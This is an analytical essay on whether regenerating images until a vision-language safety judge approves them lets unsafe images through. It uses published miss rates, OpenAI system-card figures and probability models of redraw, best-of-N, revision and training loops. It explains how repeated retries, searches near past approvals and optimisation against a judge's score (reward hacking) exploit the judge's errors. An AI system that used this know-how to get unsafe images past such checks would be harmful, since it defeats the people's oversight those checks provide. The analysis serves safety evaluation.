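# Does generating images until a vision-language safety judge approves them select for images that fool the judge?

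## How a generate-and-check loop works

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Companies that offer generators forbid some pictures (sexual images of real people, gore, extremist propaganda), so they usually add a second program, the judge, to check the output. The judge may be an ordinary image classifier, but it is often a vision-language model, which takes in an image and text and answers in text. The vision-language model compares the picture with a written safety policy and approves or rejects it.

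After the judge rejects a picture, the system can give up, or it can generate another and check that one too. A system that keeps trying until the judge approves a picture runs a generate-and-check loop. Because the judge can make mistakes, the approved picture may still be unsafe. Does such a loop deliver safe images, or unsafe ones that the judge fails to recognise?

People have run the loop by hand for years. Boykis (2022) was illustrating a blog post with Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable generator, when a prompt about dolphins returned a black square. The generator's built-in filter had classified the picture as indecent. The official advice was to "try tweaking your prompt or using a different seed". Retrying helps only if the rejection depended on the particular picture. Ventura, in *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, reported the same black square for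 every prompt, including the tutorial's own astronaut on a horse. One possible cause raised in the discussion was a graphics-card fault, which new seeds would not fix.

### The generator

A diffusion model, a widely used kind of image generator, starts with a grid of random numbers, called noise, and passes it many times through a neural network. Each pass removes a little of the noise, and the prompt influences which picture emerges. *FlowGuard* (2026), a method for catching unsafe images while they are still forming, describes the usual sequence, in which the model draws the starting noise from a normal distribution, applies the denoising step T times, and decodes the resulting compressed picture into pixels. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, so a new seed with the same prompt gives a different picture of the same thing.

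OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI described it as autoregressive, unlike the earlier DALL·E, which was a diffusion model. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random based on the pieces before it. The difference matters little for a checking loop, because with either kind of model a prompt allows many possible pictures, and each run samples one of them.

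The generator G turns a prompt p and random noise z into a finished image x = G(p, z). To act on a rejection, a system has to change p, z, G or x, and how strongly the judge steers the output depends largely on which one it changes.

### The judge and its two kinds of error

A judge can return a verdict, a score or a written criticism. Stable Diffusion's original filter gave only a verdict, safe or unsafe. A researcher told CVPR Daily that the model's makers had added a classifier for things such as nudity, and that a positive result produced a black image. A score carries more information. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* describes a moderation tool, supplied by OpenAI to a child-safety hackathon, that returns category flags with confidence scores for text and images. Google Cloud offers developers rounded safety scores and a choice of how strictly to filter, according to its *Configure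 Responsible AI safety settings*. A threshold turns a score into a verdict, and a stricter threshold lets through fewer unsafe images but blocks more safe ones. A vision-language model can also write a criticism that names what is wrong with the picture, or even propose a better prompt, as the judge does in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025).

A written policy lets the operator change the rules without building a new classifier. It also lets the rules depend on context, as they often must. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two women pole dancing, which may be acceptable at a party but would offend social convention at a funeral. A detector that looks only for bare skin cannot distinguish the two cases.

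Since the judge can be wrong, "unsafe" needs a definition that does not refer to it. An unsafe image is one that careful human reviewers applying the policy would reject, whatever the judge says. A miss is an unsafe image that the judge approves. Three rates then describe most of what happens in a loop:

- The unsafe rate, u, is the share of a prompt's images that are unsafe before any checking.
- The miss rate, m, is the share of unsafe images that the judge approves.
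- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe images that the judge rejects. Boykis's dolphins look like a false alarm.

The rate of unsafe images depends on both the prompt and the generator, and a prompt's wording can be a poor guide to it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the prompt "naked running is forbidden" may still produce explicit pictures, because image generators handle prohibition badly.

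Suppose 10% of the images generated for a prompt are unsafe (u), and the judge approves 10% of unsafe images (m) and rejects 5% of safe ones (f). Out of 1,000 images, the judge approves 10 of the 100 unsafe ones and 855 of the 900 safe ones. So 10 of the 865 approved images are unsafe, a little over 1%.

### Five uses of a verdict

A system can do at least five things with the judge's answer. In order of how strongly the answer steers what comes out, they are:

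1. *Block and stop.* Input: a prompt. Generate one image and show it to the judge. Output: the image if the judge approves, otherwise a refusal or a blank.
2. *Redraw.* Input: a prompt and a limit on attempts. Generate an image and show it to the judge. After a rejection, throw the image away and generate another from the same prompt with fresh noise. Output: the first approved image, or nothing once the attempts run out.
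3. *Best-of-N.* Input: a prompt and a number N. Generate N images and have the judge score them all. Output: the image with the highest score.
4. *Revision loop.* Input: a prompt. Generate an image and show it to the judge. After an objection, change the prompt or the image in response, then generate and check again. Output: an approved image, or nothing if the system gives up.
5. *Training.* Input: a generator and many prompts. Generate images, have the judge score them, and adjust the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. Output: a different generator.

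Blocking does not change p, z or G. The judge's verdict determines whether the system releases an image, but it does not affect the next image. *FlowGuard* is also a blocking system, but it acts earlier. A classifier inspects rough previews at a few early denoising steps, and the system abandons the image if the estimated risk reaches a threshold.

Redrawing changes z, but the rejection gives no information about which z to try next, so the tenth attempt is drawn from the same distribution of images as the first. A developer who requests six images at once from a service that silently drops the ones its filter rejects is, in effect, running a redraw loop with six attempts.

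In best-of-N, all the candidates still come from the unaltered generator, but the system keeps the one the judge scores highest, and a larger N makes the selection stricter. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this during denoising. It runs a tournament among several candidate repairs of a partly formed image and accepts a repair only if it improves compliance with the policy while keeping the image faithful to the prompt and good to look at. A search can go further and use the judge's score to decide which noise or partly formed images to pursue, which puts it somewhere between best-of-N and revision.

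Revision changes p or edits x directly. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a checker labels the image safe or unsafe. If the image is unsafe, the system adds a phrase to the prompt asking for a safe, illustrated style and generates again. In *ReVision* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the offending part of the image, and the system replaces only that part. With revision, the judge's answer shapes the next candidate. If the judge fails to recognize some kinds of unsafe image, a revision can produce one of them, and the loop will stop when the judge approves it.

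Training changes G, so the judge's preferences, including mistaken ones, affect every image G later generates, even when no judge is running.

### Three meanings of "the loop fools the judge"

People who worry that a loop will fool its judge may mean any of three problems. Each needs a different remedy, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An unsafe image may get through because the judge makes an ordinary mistake. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that steers a diffusion model away from unsafe images whenever a safety function signals danger. In some experiments, that function was a trained classifier, which sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the safety filter never switched on. This happened even though nothing had searched for the classifier's weak points. Any judge will be wrong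 about some images, so a system that generates one image and checks it once has the same problem.

Misses may also become a larger share of approved images without the judge getting any worse. Suppose the judge from the worked example, with m = 10% and f = 5%, checks images from a prompt with u = 90%. Out of 1,000 images, 900 are unsafe and 90 of them pass, while 100 are safe and 95 of them pass. Nearly half of the approved images are therefore unsafe, even though the judge still catches 90% of unsafe images. Under block and stop, this prompt would usually deliver nothing, because the judge rejects more than four images in five. A redraw loop keeps generating until an image passes, and that image has a nearly even chance of being unsafe.

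The most serious possibility is that the search moves towards images that trigger the judge's errors. The judge's answers influence which images the process puts forward, and the judge is unusually bad at recognising the unsafe ones among them, so a miss rate measured on ordinary images no longer applies. Researchers call the general phenomenon over-optimization, or reward hacking. Selection is so strong that the judge's score keeps rising while true safety stalls or falls. This requires no intent, only a score with errors and a process that favours high scores. Plain redrawing cannot produce it for a fixed prompt, because the judge's verdicts don't affect the next draw. Best-of-N, guided search, revision and training all can, in principle. How much they do so in practice has to be measured, and may differ among the four.

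### What deployed systems do

The most detailed public accounts of the safety checks in a deployed image generator come from OpenAI. In the system described by the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), safety classifiers first examine the request and refuse it if it breaks the rules. A "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies, then checks the text and any pictures the user supplied. If these pass, the generator makes the image, and the same safety model checks it before the user sees it. The system blocks the image if this check finds a violation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the version released in September 2026, describes the same structure, with a language model for the first check.

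Both cards describe blocking, but neither describes automatic redrawing after a rejection. The "thinking mode" that arrived with Images 2.0 can produce several images from one prompt and, as Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reported, can verify its own outputs. The reported purpose of that checking is a more reliable picture, and OpenAI does not describe a safety rejection as the trigger for another attempt. Thinking mode does lower u, because OpenAI trained the model to turn a harmful request into a harmless one before drawing anything. On prompts written to provoke violations, an automated grader found that 6.7% of thinking mode's images broke policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

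OpenAI's April and September cards report different measures. The April card's "remaining undetected" figure is the miss rate for the prompt and image checks combined. The September card gives the share of all test prompts that end with an unsafe image on the screen, which is just over 1% for the larger model. That share depends on both how often the generator produces unsafe images and how often the checks miss them.

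Other companies describe a similar practice. Google Cloud tells developers that its Gemini image models may refuse an unsafe prompt, or that filters may block the prompt or the response. McDowell (2026), of the video company Runway, writes in *Moderation in Real Time* that a finished generation is "either blocked or presented to the user". Live video is harder to moderate because the user watches while the model generates it. Runway therefore sends frames to a fast judge during the stream and halts it when a frame fails. The check takes under half a second on average, and in testing some borderline requests produced brief glimpses of prohibited content before the stream stopped.

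Users and software can create a loop around a system that only blocks an image and stops. *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity* is a developer's complaint that a Google image model filtered out a plain portrait of a man in a suit. The error message ends with advice to rephrase the prompt, and a developer who does so is running a revision loop by hand. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, another user found that retrying enough times eventually worked but used up credits and quota, though it is unclear whether a safety filter caused those failures. *API Issue*, a developer's report on OpenAI's image service, describes how a request for six images may return a safety error and no images, or sometimes just fewer than six. Any software that responds by asking again runs a redraw loop on top of the blocking system.

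These loops process a very large number of images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, reports 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface, up from the more than 3 billion OpenAI reported in September. Most of those requests are surely harmless, and error rates measured on deliberately provocative test prompts do not apply to them. Even so, missing one unsafe image per million generated would let through 4,000 a week.

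## How often image safety judges are wrong

Generating images until a judge approves one can exploit only the mistakes that judge makes. Published tests imply that checking systems miss from under 1% to more than half of unsafe images, depending on the system, the kind of content and who decided what counted as unsafe.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images

OpenAI tested the safety system around ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to elicit forbidden images, and an automated grader labelled the results. With Sunburst, one of the release's two models, 77.0% of cases ended in a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe image would have reached the user in the remaining 1.09%.

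Most of the test prompts gave the system nothing unsafe to catch, so a miss rate needs a smaller denominator. If every blocked case counts as an unsafe image caught, the miss rate of the whole system is

1.09 / (21.9 + 1.09) ≈ 4.7%.

The same calculation gives 6.8% for Flare, the release's other model, and 6.6% for the older ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's baseline. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the versions in the share of unsafe images shown, so Sunburst's lower figure may be due to chance.

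The true miss rate could well be higher than 4.7%. Some blocks stopped a request before any image existed, and some of those requests might have produced harmless pictures. Removing them from the denominator would raise the miss rate. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors. If the judge and the grader both label an unsafe image safe, it is counted in the 77.0%. If one in a hundred of those "safe" images were unsafe, the miss rate would be 7.8%. Grader errors in the other direction would lower it. OpenAI fixed the prompts in advance, so the test measures ordinary mistakes, not what happens when a system keeps trying after a block.

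The figures for Sunburst vary widely by category. The last column applies the same sum to each row.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
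| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |

Some of these rows are based on very few cases. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts per category, but the extremism percentages fit a set of as few as 39 prompts, with six blocked. A system that missed 40% of unsafe images would catch six out of six about one time in twenty. The wrongdoing percentages fit 245 prompts, with seven misses among 32 unsafe cases, which puts the miss rate between about 11% and 39%. Wrongdoing is almost certainly harder for this system than sexual content, but the order of the categories in between is unreliable.

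These figures all combine checks on the request with the check on the picture. The April evaluation of Images 2.0 is more useful for a loop whose judge checks only the picture, because OpenAI scored each layer separately on images that the grader had labeled unsafe. The image judge alone caught 598 of 685, a miss rate of 12.7%. Adding the prompt check lowered the miss rate to 3.9%.

The same judge did worse on images from thinking mode. It caught 357 of 464 unsafe images, a miss rate of 23.1%. A likely explanation is that thinking mode had already turned the blatant requests into harmless images, so the unsafe ones that remained were subtler. OpenAI also ran the same prompts repeatedly to collect enough unsafe images, so a few difficult prompts may account for many of the misses. Either way, the miss rate depends on the images as well as the judge, and changing the images can nearly double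 it.

The share of images that are unsafe and undetected also depends on the test. In April, it was 0.9% for Images 2.0, while the September baseline for the same model was 1.64%. The cards give no reason for the gap, but either different prompts or a stricter grader could produce it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6, released in November, so the September figures describe the previous version.

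### Judges compared with human reviewers

An automated grader is itself a judge, so its accuracy has to be checked against human labels. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three candidate checkers for its study of 82,880 generated images. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 400 images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, the source of the black squares, matched the final labels on 59.0% of images, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The classifier from an earlier research project, Unsafe Diffusion, matched on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a checking service for developers, matched on 89.2%. These percentages count both misses and false alarms as disagreement, so they give neither m nor f.

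The annotators did not always agree with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.786. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if each person handed out the same number of "unsafe" labels at random. If the annotators called between a fifth and a half of the images unsafe, a kappa of 0.786 means that they agreed on 89% to 93%. They therefore disagreed on roughly one image in ten. Each discussion came down on one side, so the average annotator departed from the final labels on about one image in twenty. The Moderation API departed from them on about one in nine. By this measure the best of the three checkers made around twice as many errors as a single trained person, which is respectable, though a single person is not an especially high standard.

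The mistakes a judge makes depend partly on how its developers trained it. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by a team at Google, describes a judge that anyone can download, made by giving the vision-language model Gemma 3 further training. The team collected training images in three ways:

- An image generator made about 10,000 pictures per policy, from prompts that combined topics, settings, places and art styles.
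- A text classifier picked out web images whose captions suggested a possible violation, and the team kept 120,000 of them.
- The team also generated pictures from prompts that ShieldGemma's predecessor had classified differently from a much larger model, to get more borderline cases.

Gemini 2 Flash, another Google model, labelled the training data using the policy and a few examples. This avoided most of the cost of human annotation, but ShieldGemma 2 could learn Gemini's mistakes. Half of the training examples required only a yes or no, and the other half also required a short reason.

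To get a score, the developers compare how likely the model is to answer "Yes" (a violation) or "No":

score = (e^(L_yes/T) + α) / (e^(L_yes/T) + e^(L_no/T) + 2α).

L_yes and L_no are the log-likelihoods of the two answers. T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between them, and α pulls uncertain scores towards one half.

The team reports precision and recall on roughly 500 synthetic images per policy. Precision is the share of rejected images that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the judge rejects, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The team also gives the proportion of unsafe images in each set, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from these three figures.

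| Policy | Precision | Recall | Miss rate (m) | False-alarm rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% | 89.7% | 10.3% | about 8% |
| Dangerous content | 95.6% | 91.9% | 8.1% | about 9% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% | 90.4% | 9.6% | about 10% |

A judge trained to detect unsafe images, tested by its own developers at the best threshold, missed about one unsafe image in ten. A judge can easily get a low miss rate by also rejecting many acceptable images. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model given the same violence policy, missed no unsafe images, but its precision of 40.2% means that it rejected about 70% of the acceptable ones, so a loop built on it would discard most of the good images it generated.

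The borderline training images mostly reduced false alarms. They cut misses by only about one percentage point for danger and violence, and misses of sexual content rose slightly. ShieldGemma 2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.6% for sexual content on Google's own test but 64.2% on UnsafeBench, an outside collection of images. Part of that drop may come from a different proportion of unsafe images, which changes precision even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

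### How often judges disagree with each other

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, assembled 1.5 million safety judgements about images and about conversations concerning images. Three existing judges rated the conversations and often disagreed about the same item. One of the three reads only text, so some of the disagreement must come from its not seeing the picture. Wang and colleagues converted the votes into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, instead of taking a simple majority.

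Two OpenAI models labeled the images independently, and Wang and colleagues discarded every image on which the labels conflicted. This makes the training data cleaner, but a test set built the same way leaves out many hard cases. Current judges still did poorly on the 1,000 images held back for testing. The best F1 was 77.0%, from one of the team's own models, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 25.9%. LLaVAGuard scored 75.6% on its developers' own test set and 50.1% on this one. Judges tend to do best under the policy they were trained on, so some of their apparent errors may come from differences in how policies define unsafe images, not from misreading the images.

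Leng and colleagues' results show how often, at a minimum, two safety judges disagree about images. They gave 30 unsafe prompts to several generators and made ten images per prompt with each. For a generator called Bagel, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier flagged 62.0% of the images and the Moderation API flagged 47.3%, so the two disagreed on at least 14.7%. For another, Janus, the API flagged more than the classifier, at least 54.3% compared with 39.0%, so they disagreed on at least 15.3%. Neither judge is consistently stricter, so changing a single threshold could not make them agree.

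A third checker, NSFW-detector, did much worse by the API's standard. It let through 56% of the Bagel images that the API classified as unsafe, and those it let through made up 26.7% of Bagel's output before filtering.

### Random, systematic and disputed errors

Two judges can both have a miss rate of 10% but make different kinds of errors. Let a(x) be the probability that a judge approves an unsafe image x on one call. The miss rate is the average of a(x) over all unsafe images. If a(x) = 0.1 for every unsafe image, the judge's errors are random, and a second call would usually reverse a miss. Now suppose that the harm lies in a caption in a tenth of the unsafe images. A judge that always approves those images and always rejects the other unsafe ones also has a miss rate of 10%, but its errors are systematic.

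Calling the judge twice per image can distinguish these cases, which a single call cannot. The chance that both calls approve an unsafe image is the average of a(x)², which equals m² plus the variance of a(x) across images. This is 1% for the random judge but still 10% for the systematic judge. Requiring several approvals therefore reduces random error but not systematic error. The grader in OpenAI's April evaluation takes the consensus of ten judgements, which should remove most of its random mistakes. If the model misreads a certain kind of picture every time, however, all ten judgements will be wrong.

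When a judge's errors are random, a system can get an unsafe image approved by resubmitting it. If it submits one unsafe image to the random judge up to ten times, stopping at the first approval, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But an approval doesn't help a search choose which image to try next, because every other unsafe image has the same one-in-ten chance of being approved.

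Asking the systematic judge again about a rejected image achieves nothing, but if it approves one picture with a harmful caption, it will approve similar pictures too. A search that stays close to its last success can keep producing these pictures until they make up nearly all of the unsafe images, up from a tenth. The miss rate on what the search produces then rises from 10% towards 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

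The distinction between random and systematic errors is less clear when the judge is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same image. Resubmitting an identical image no longer helps, but a slightly altered one may get a different answer. If the judge's mistakes are scattered without a pattern, the search still can't use earlier results to find them. If similar images tend to share a mistake, a search that makes small changes can find the region where they do, and the error is systematic for practical purposes.

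Real judges clearly make some systematic errors. *ShieldGemma 2* acknowledges a limitation close to the caption example, placing harm that arises from combining a harmless picture with overlaid text outside the model's scope. The difference between 0.6% and 22% in OpenAI's categories also points this way, since random errors that were equally likely for all unsafe images would not be concentrated in wrongdoing. Wang and colleagues offer weaker evidence from conversations. They trained small add-on classifiers to predict the verdicts of three judges, and the predictions were right 81% to 90% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from easy cases on which all judges agree, but the classifiers could not have predicted the verdicts this well if the verdicts were mostly noise.

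Other errors count as errors only under one reading of the policy. When the ShieldGemma team relabelled part of UnsafeBench under Google's policies, the number of images labelled unsafe fell sharply. A judge that followed the original labels would raise many false alarms when measured against the new ones. People applying a single scale also differ. Wang and colleagues asked annotators which of two items was riskier and compared the answers with their model's 0-to-100 scores. The annotators confirmed the model's order 96.6% of the time when the scores were at least 50 points apart, but 34.4% of the time when they were less than 5 points apart. Most of the other answers for these close pairs were ties.

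A search can exploit a disputed case only if the judge is consistently lenient about it. The search will then find that kind of image as reliably as it finds any other systematic error, and whether the results count as misses will depend on how strict the reviewer is. More calls to the judge or a more capable model cannot resolve that disagreement, so the operator has to decide what the policy forbids.

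## Redrawing at random until the judge approves

A rejection in a redraw loop doesn't affect the next image, so an unsafe image approved on a prompt's tenth attempt is no better at fooling the judge than one approved on the first. Redrawing still lets more unsafe images through, because the prompts most likely to produce them get the most attempts.

### One prompt, many attempts

Take a single prompt, and let u, m and f be the rates for that prompt's own images. Each attempt ends in one of three ways. With probability um, the generator makes an unsafe image and the judge misses it. With probability (1 − u)(1 − f), the image is safe and the judge approves it. Otherwise the judge rejects the image. The chance that an attempt ends in approval is therefore

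s = um + (1 − u)(1 − f).

To deliver an unsafe image on attempt k, the loop must go through k − 1 rejections and then a miss, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · um. The probability that it delivers any image on attempt k is (1 − s)^(k−1) · s. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the unsafe share of approved images:

um / s = um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

The factor (1 − s)^(k−1) cancels, so the result doesn't depend on k. An image approved on the fortieth attempt is exactly as likely to be unsafe as one approved on the first, and raising the limit on attempts doesn't change the share of approved images that are unsafe. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the same result for a language model that retries a step until a checker accepts it, and show that the loop needs 1/s attempts on average.

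The formula is easier to read as odds:

(unsafe : safe among approved images) = u/(1 − u) × m/(1 − f).

The judge from the earlier examples, with m = 10% and f = 5%, divides the odds by 9.5 for any prompt. If u = 90%, the odds fall from nine to one to about even.

Because of the term 1 − f, false alarms make a redraw loop less safe. In a system that blocks an image and stops, a false alarm leaves the user without a picture but doesn't change how many unsafe images get out. In a redraw loop, it leads to another attempt, and so to another chance of a miss. With u and m both at 10% and no limit on attempts, 1.2% of requests end with an unsafe image if f is 5%, and 3.6% do if f is 70%, as it was for GPT-4o mini. A stricter judge makes the loop safer only if it lowers m by a larger proportion than it lowers 1 − f.

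The number of attempts does affect how often the loop delivers anything at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a system with an imperfect verifier ends up with a correct answer after N tries. For images, let a = (1 − u)(1 − f), the chance that one attempt yields a safe, approved image. The chance of delivering a safe image within N attempts is then

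S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the safe share of approved images, and the second is the chance that the judge approves at least one image in N attempts. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S_N approaches a ceiling of a/s.

Iyengar's formula describes a system that generates all N candidates and then picks one of the accepted ones at random. The proof gives every candidate a random arrival time and picks the earliest one that the verifier accepts. Since the arrival order is random, the earliest accepted candidate is a random pick from all the accepted ones, so the formula also holds for a loop that stops at its first approval.

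The chance of delivering an unsafe image has the same form, with um in place of a, and its ceiling is um/s. For the prompt with u = 90%, m = 10% and f = 5%, the outcomes are:

| Limit on attempts | Safe image delivered | Unsafe image delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 32.9% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 42.4% | 12.9% |
| None | 51.4% | 48.6% | 0% |

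Allowing ten attempts raises the chance that a request ends in an unsafe image from 9% to 42%, even though the judge's accuracy and the unsafe share of approved images stay the same. The increase comes from requests that would have been refused after one attempt but now end in an image, which is unsafe about half the time.

Some prompts never produce a safe image. With u = 1, everything the judge approves is unsafe, and the chance that it approves something within N attempts is

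1 − (1 − m)^N.

If a prompt produces only unsafe images, a judge that misses 5% of them will approve at least one within ten attempts 40% of the time, and within a hundred attempts 99% of the time. Even with a 1% miss rate, the chance within a hundred attempts is 63%. Each further attempt adds only risk, since none can produce a safe image.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows the same effect with language models. Bae replayed stored attempts at difficult maths and programming problems and added artificial errors to the verifier. A problem left the pool as soon as the verifier accepted an answer, right or wrong. When the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers and the budget averaged 16 attempts per problem, most of the hopeless problems left with a wrong answer. The formula gives 56% for exactly 16 attempts.

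Bae studied whether it helps to direct attempts towards the more promising problems. Rejecting 20% of right answers hardly reduced the benefit, but accepting 5% of wrong ones nearly eliminated it. The models solved these problems on only 1% to 9% of attempts, so accepting 5% of the wrong answers let through about as many wrong answers as right ones. An image loop has the same problem with any prompt for which the judge approves about as many unsafe images as safe ones, which happens when um is close to (1 − u)(1 − f).

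### Prompts that differ

Everything so far concerns a single prompt, but an operator runs the loop on many prompts and usually doesn't know which tend to produce unsafe images.

Suppose that 5% of prompts always produce unsafe images and 95% always produce safe ones. The judge has m = f = 5%, and its errors are independent from one image to the next. Out of a million requests, the first approvals arrive as follows:

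| Attempt | Safe images approved | Unsafe images approved | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 902,500 | 2,500 | 0.28% |
| 2nd | 45,125 | 2,375 | 5% |
| 3rd | 2,256 | 2,256 | 50% |
| 4th | 113 | 2,143 | 95% |

Almost all the safe prompts finish on the first or second attempt, while the unsafe ones are redrawn repeatedly, so unsafe prompts make up a larger share of later attempts. The judge still makes mistakes at the same rate on every attempt, and the unsafe images on the fourth attempt are no subtler than those on the first.

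The judge rejects 95% of unsafe images and 5% of safe ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is unsafe by 19, and an approval divides them by 19. The odds start at 1 to 19, and an approval on the first attempt lowers them to 1 to 361. If the judge rejects one image before approving the next, the odds return to 1 to 19. With two rejections before the approval, they are even.

If the loop has no retry limit, every prompt eventually gets an approved image, and 5% of those images are unsafe. The operator would get the same proportion without a judge, so the judge only delays the unsafe images.

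With fewer false alarms, an image approved on a later attempt would be more likely to be unsafe. If f were 0, all 950,000 safe prompts would finish on the first attempt, and every image approved after that would be unsafe. In the example, false alarms keep some safe prompts in the pool, so some of the images approved later are safe.

This also happens when the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images, as long as the judge approves safe images more readily than unsafe ones. Prompts with a higher u are rejected more often, so they make up a growing share of the prompts still running. The unsafe share of new approvals therefore rises with each attempt, towards the value of um/s for the prompts with the highest u. It stays flat only if every prompt has the same u.

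This assumes that m and f are the same for all prompts, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the false alarms all fall on a tenth of the safe prompts, whose images the judge rejects half the time, and the misses all fall on a tenth of the unsafe prompts, whose images it approves half the time. The averages are still 5%, and the first attempt still gives 902,500 safe images and 2,500 unsafe ones. From the second attempt on, safe and unsafe approvals both halve each time, so unsafe images remain 5% of each attempt's approvals. Even with no limit on attempts, only 5,000 requests end with an unsafe image, instead of 50,000, because the judge never approves anything from the other unsafe prompts.

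A redraw loop therefore does the most damage when every unsafe prompt has some chance of producing an unsafe image that the judge approves. This can happen because the judge errs at random or because each prompt occasionally produces the kind of image that the judge misreads. Systematic errors help a search most, but they are not the worst kind for a redraw loop.

### What one pass of ChatGPT Images leaves open

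OpenAI's sexual-content results show how much these differences between prompts matter. With Sunburst, 10.4% of the test prompts produced a safe image, the system blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% would have resulted in the user seeing an unsafe image. Suppose someone built a redraw loop around this system, and every block was correct but could be reversed by a new attempt.

If all the prompts were alike, each attempt would have a 10.4% chance of producing a safe image that the judge approves and a 0.52% chance of producing an unsafe one that it approves. Unlimited redrawing would then end with an unsafe image for 0.52 / (10.4 + 0.52), or about 4.8%, of prompts and a safe image for the rest.

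If each prompt instead produced only safe images or only unsafe ones, 10.4% of prompts would be safe. For the other 89.6% of prompts, the judge would miss 0.52 / 89.6, or about 0.58%, of the images on each attempt. Redrawing would add misses but no safe images, because the safe prompts would already have succeeded. If the judge instead always missed the images from a few unsafe prompts and always caught those from the others, redrawing would change nothing.

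| Assumption about the prompts | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0.52% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Always safe or always unsafe, equal miss rates | 0.52% | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| Always safe, always caught or always missed | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts that end with an unsafe image. All three assumptions fit the published row equally well. Under the middle one, nearly four in five of the images shown after 100 attempts would be unsafe. The 0.52% is uncertain because the row is consistent with just one unsafe image shown across 193 prompts.

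Generating several images from each prompt would distinguish these cases. The one-pass figures do show that prompts differ between categories. The system blocked 89.1% of sexual-content prompts but only 9.2% of political ones, so a single rejection raises the odds that a prompt came from the sexual set rather than the political one almost tenfold.

If a stream had equal numbers of political and sexual prompts, and prompts within each category were alike, about 0.9% of the images approved on the first attempt would be unsafe, then 2.7% on the second and 4.4% on the third. The share would rise because political prompts would be approved sooner, leaving a larger proportion of sexual ones. Each of the two rates of unsafe images used in this calculation seems to rest on one image, so the exact percentages mean little, but the system clearly blocks the sexual category more often than the political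 one.

### How uneven real tasks are

Researchers have studied this unevenness more closely in maths and programming, where it is easy to generate and check thousands of attempts. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from a set of 128 on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The figure calculated from its measured success rate on each problem is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. Assuming that all tasks are equally hard can therefore lead to large overestimates of what more attempts will achieve.

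Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, tracked wrong answers as well as right ones on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The few tests that come with each task served as the imperfect judge, and much larger sets of tests written by other researchers served as the truth. A program that passed the few tests but failed the larger set counted as a miss. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

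The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues say this seems surprising at first, since each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. They attribute it to the tasks falling mostly into an easy group and a hard group. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a program that passes after many failures was probably written for a hard one.

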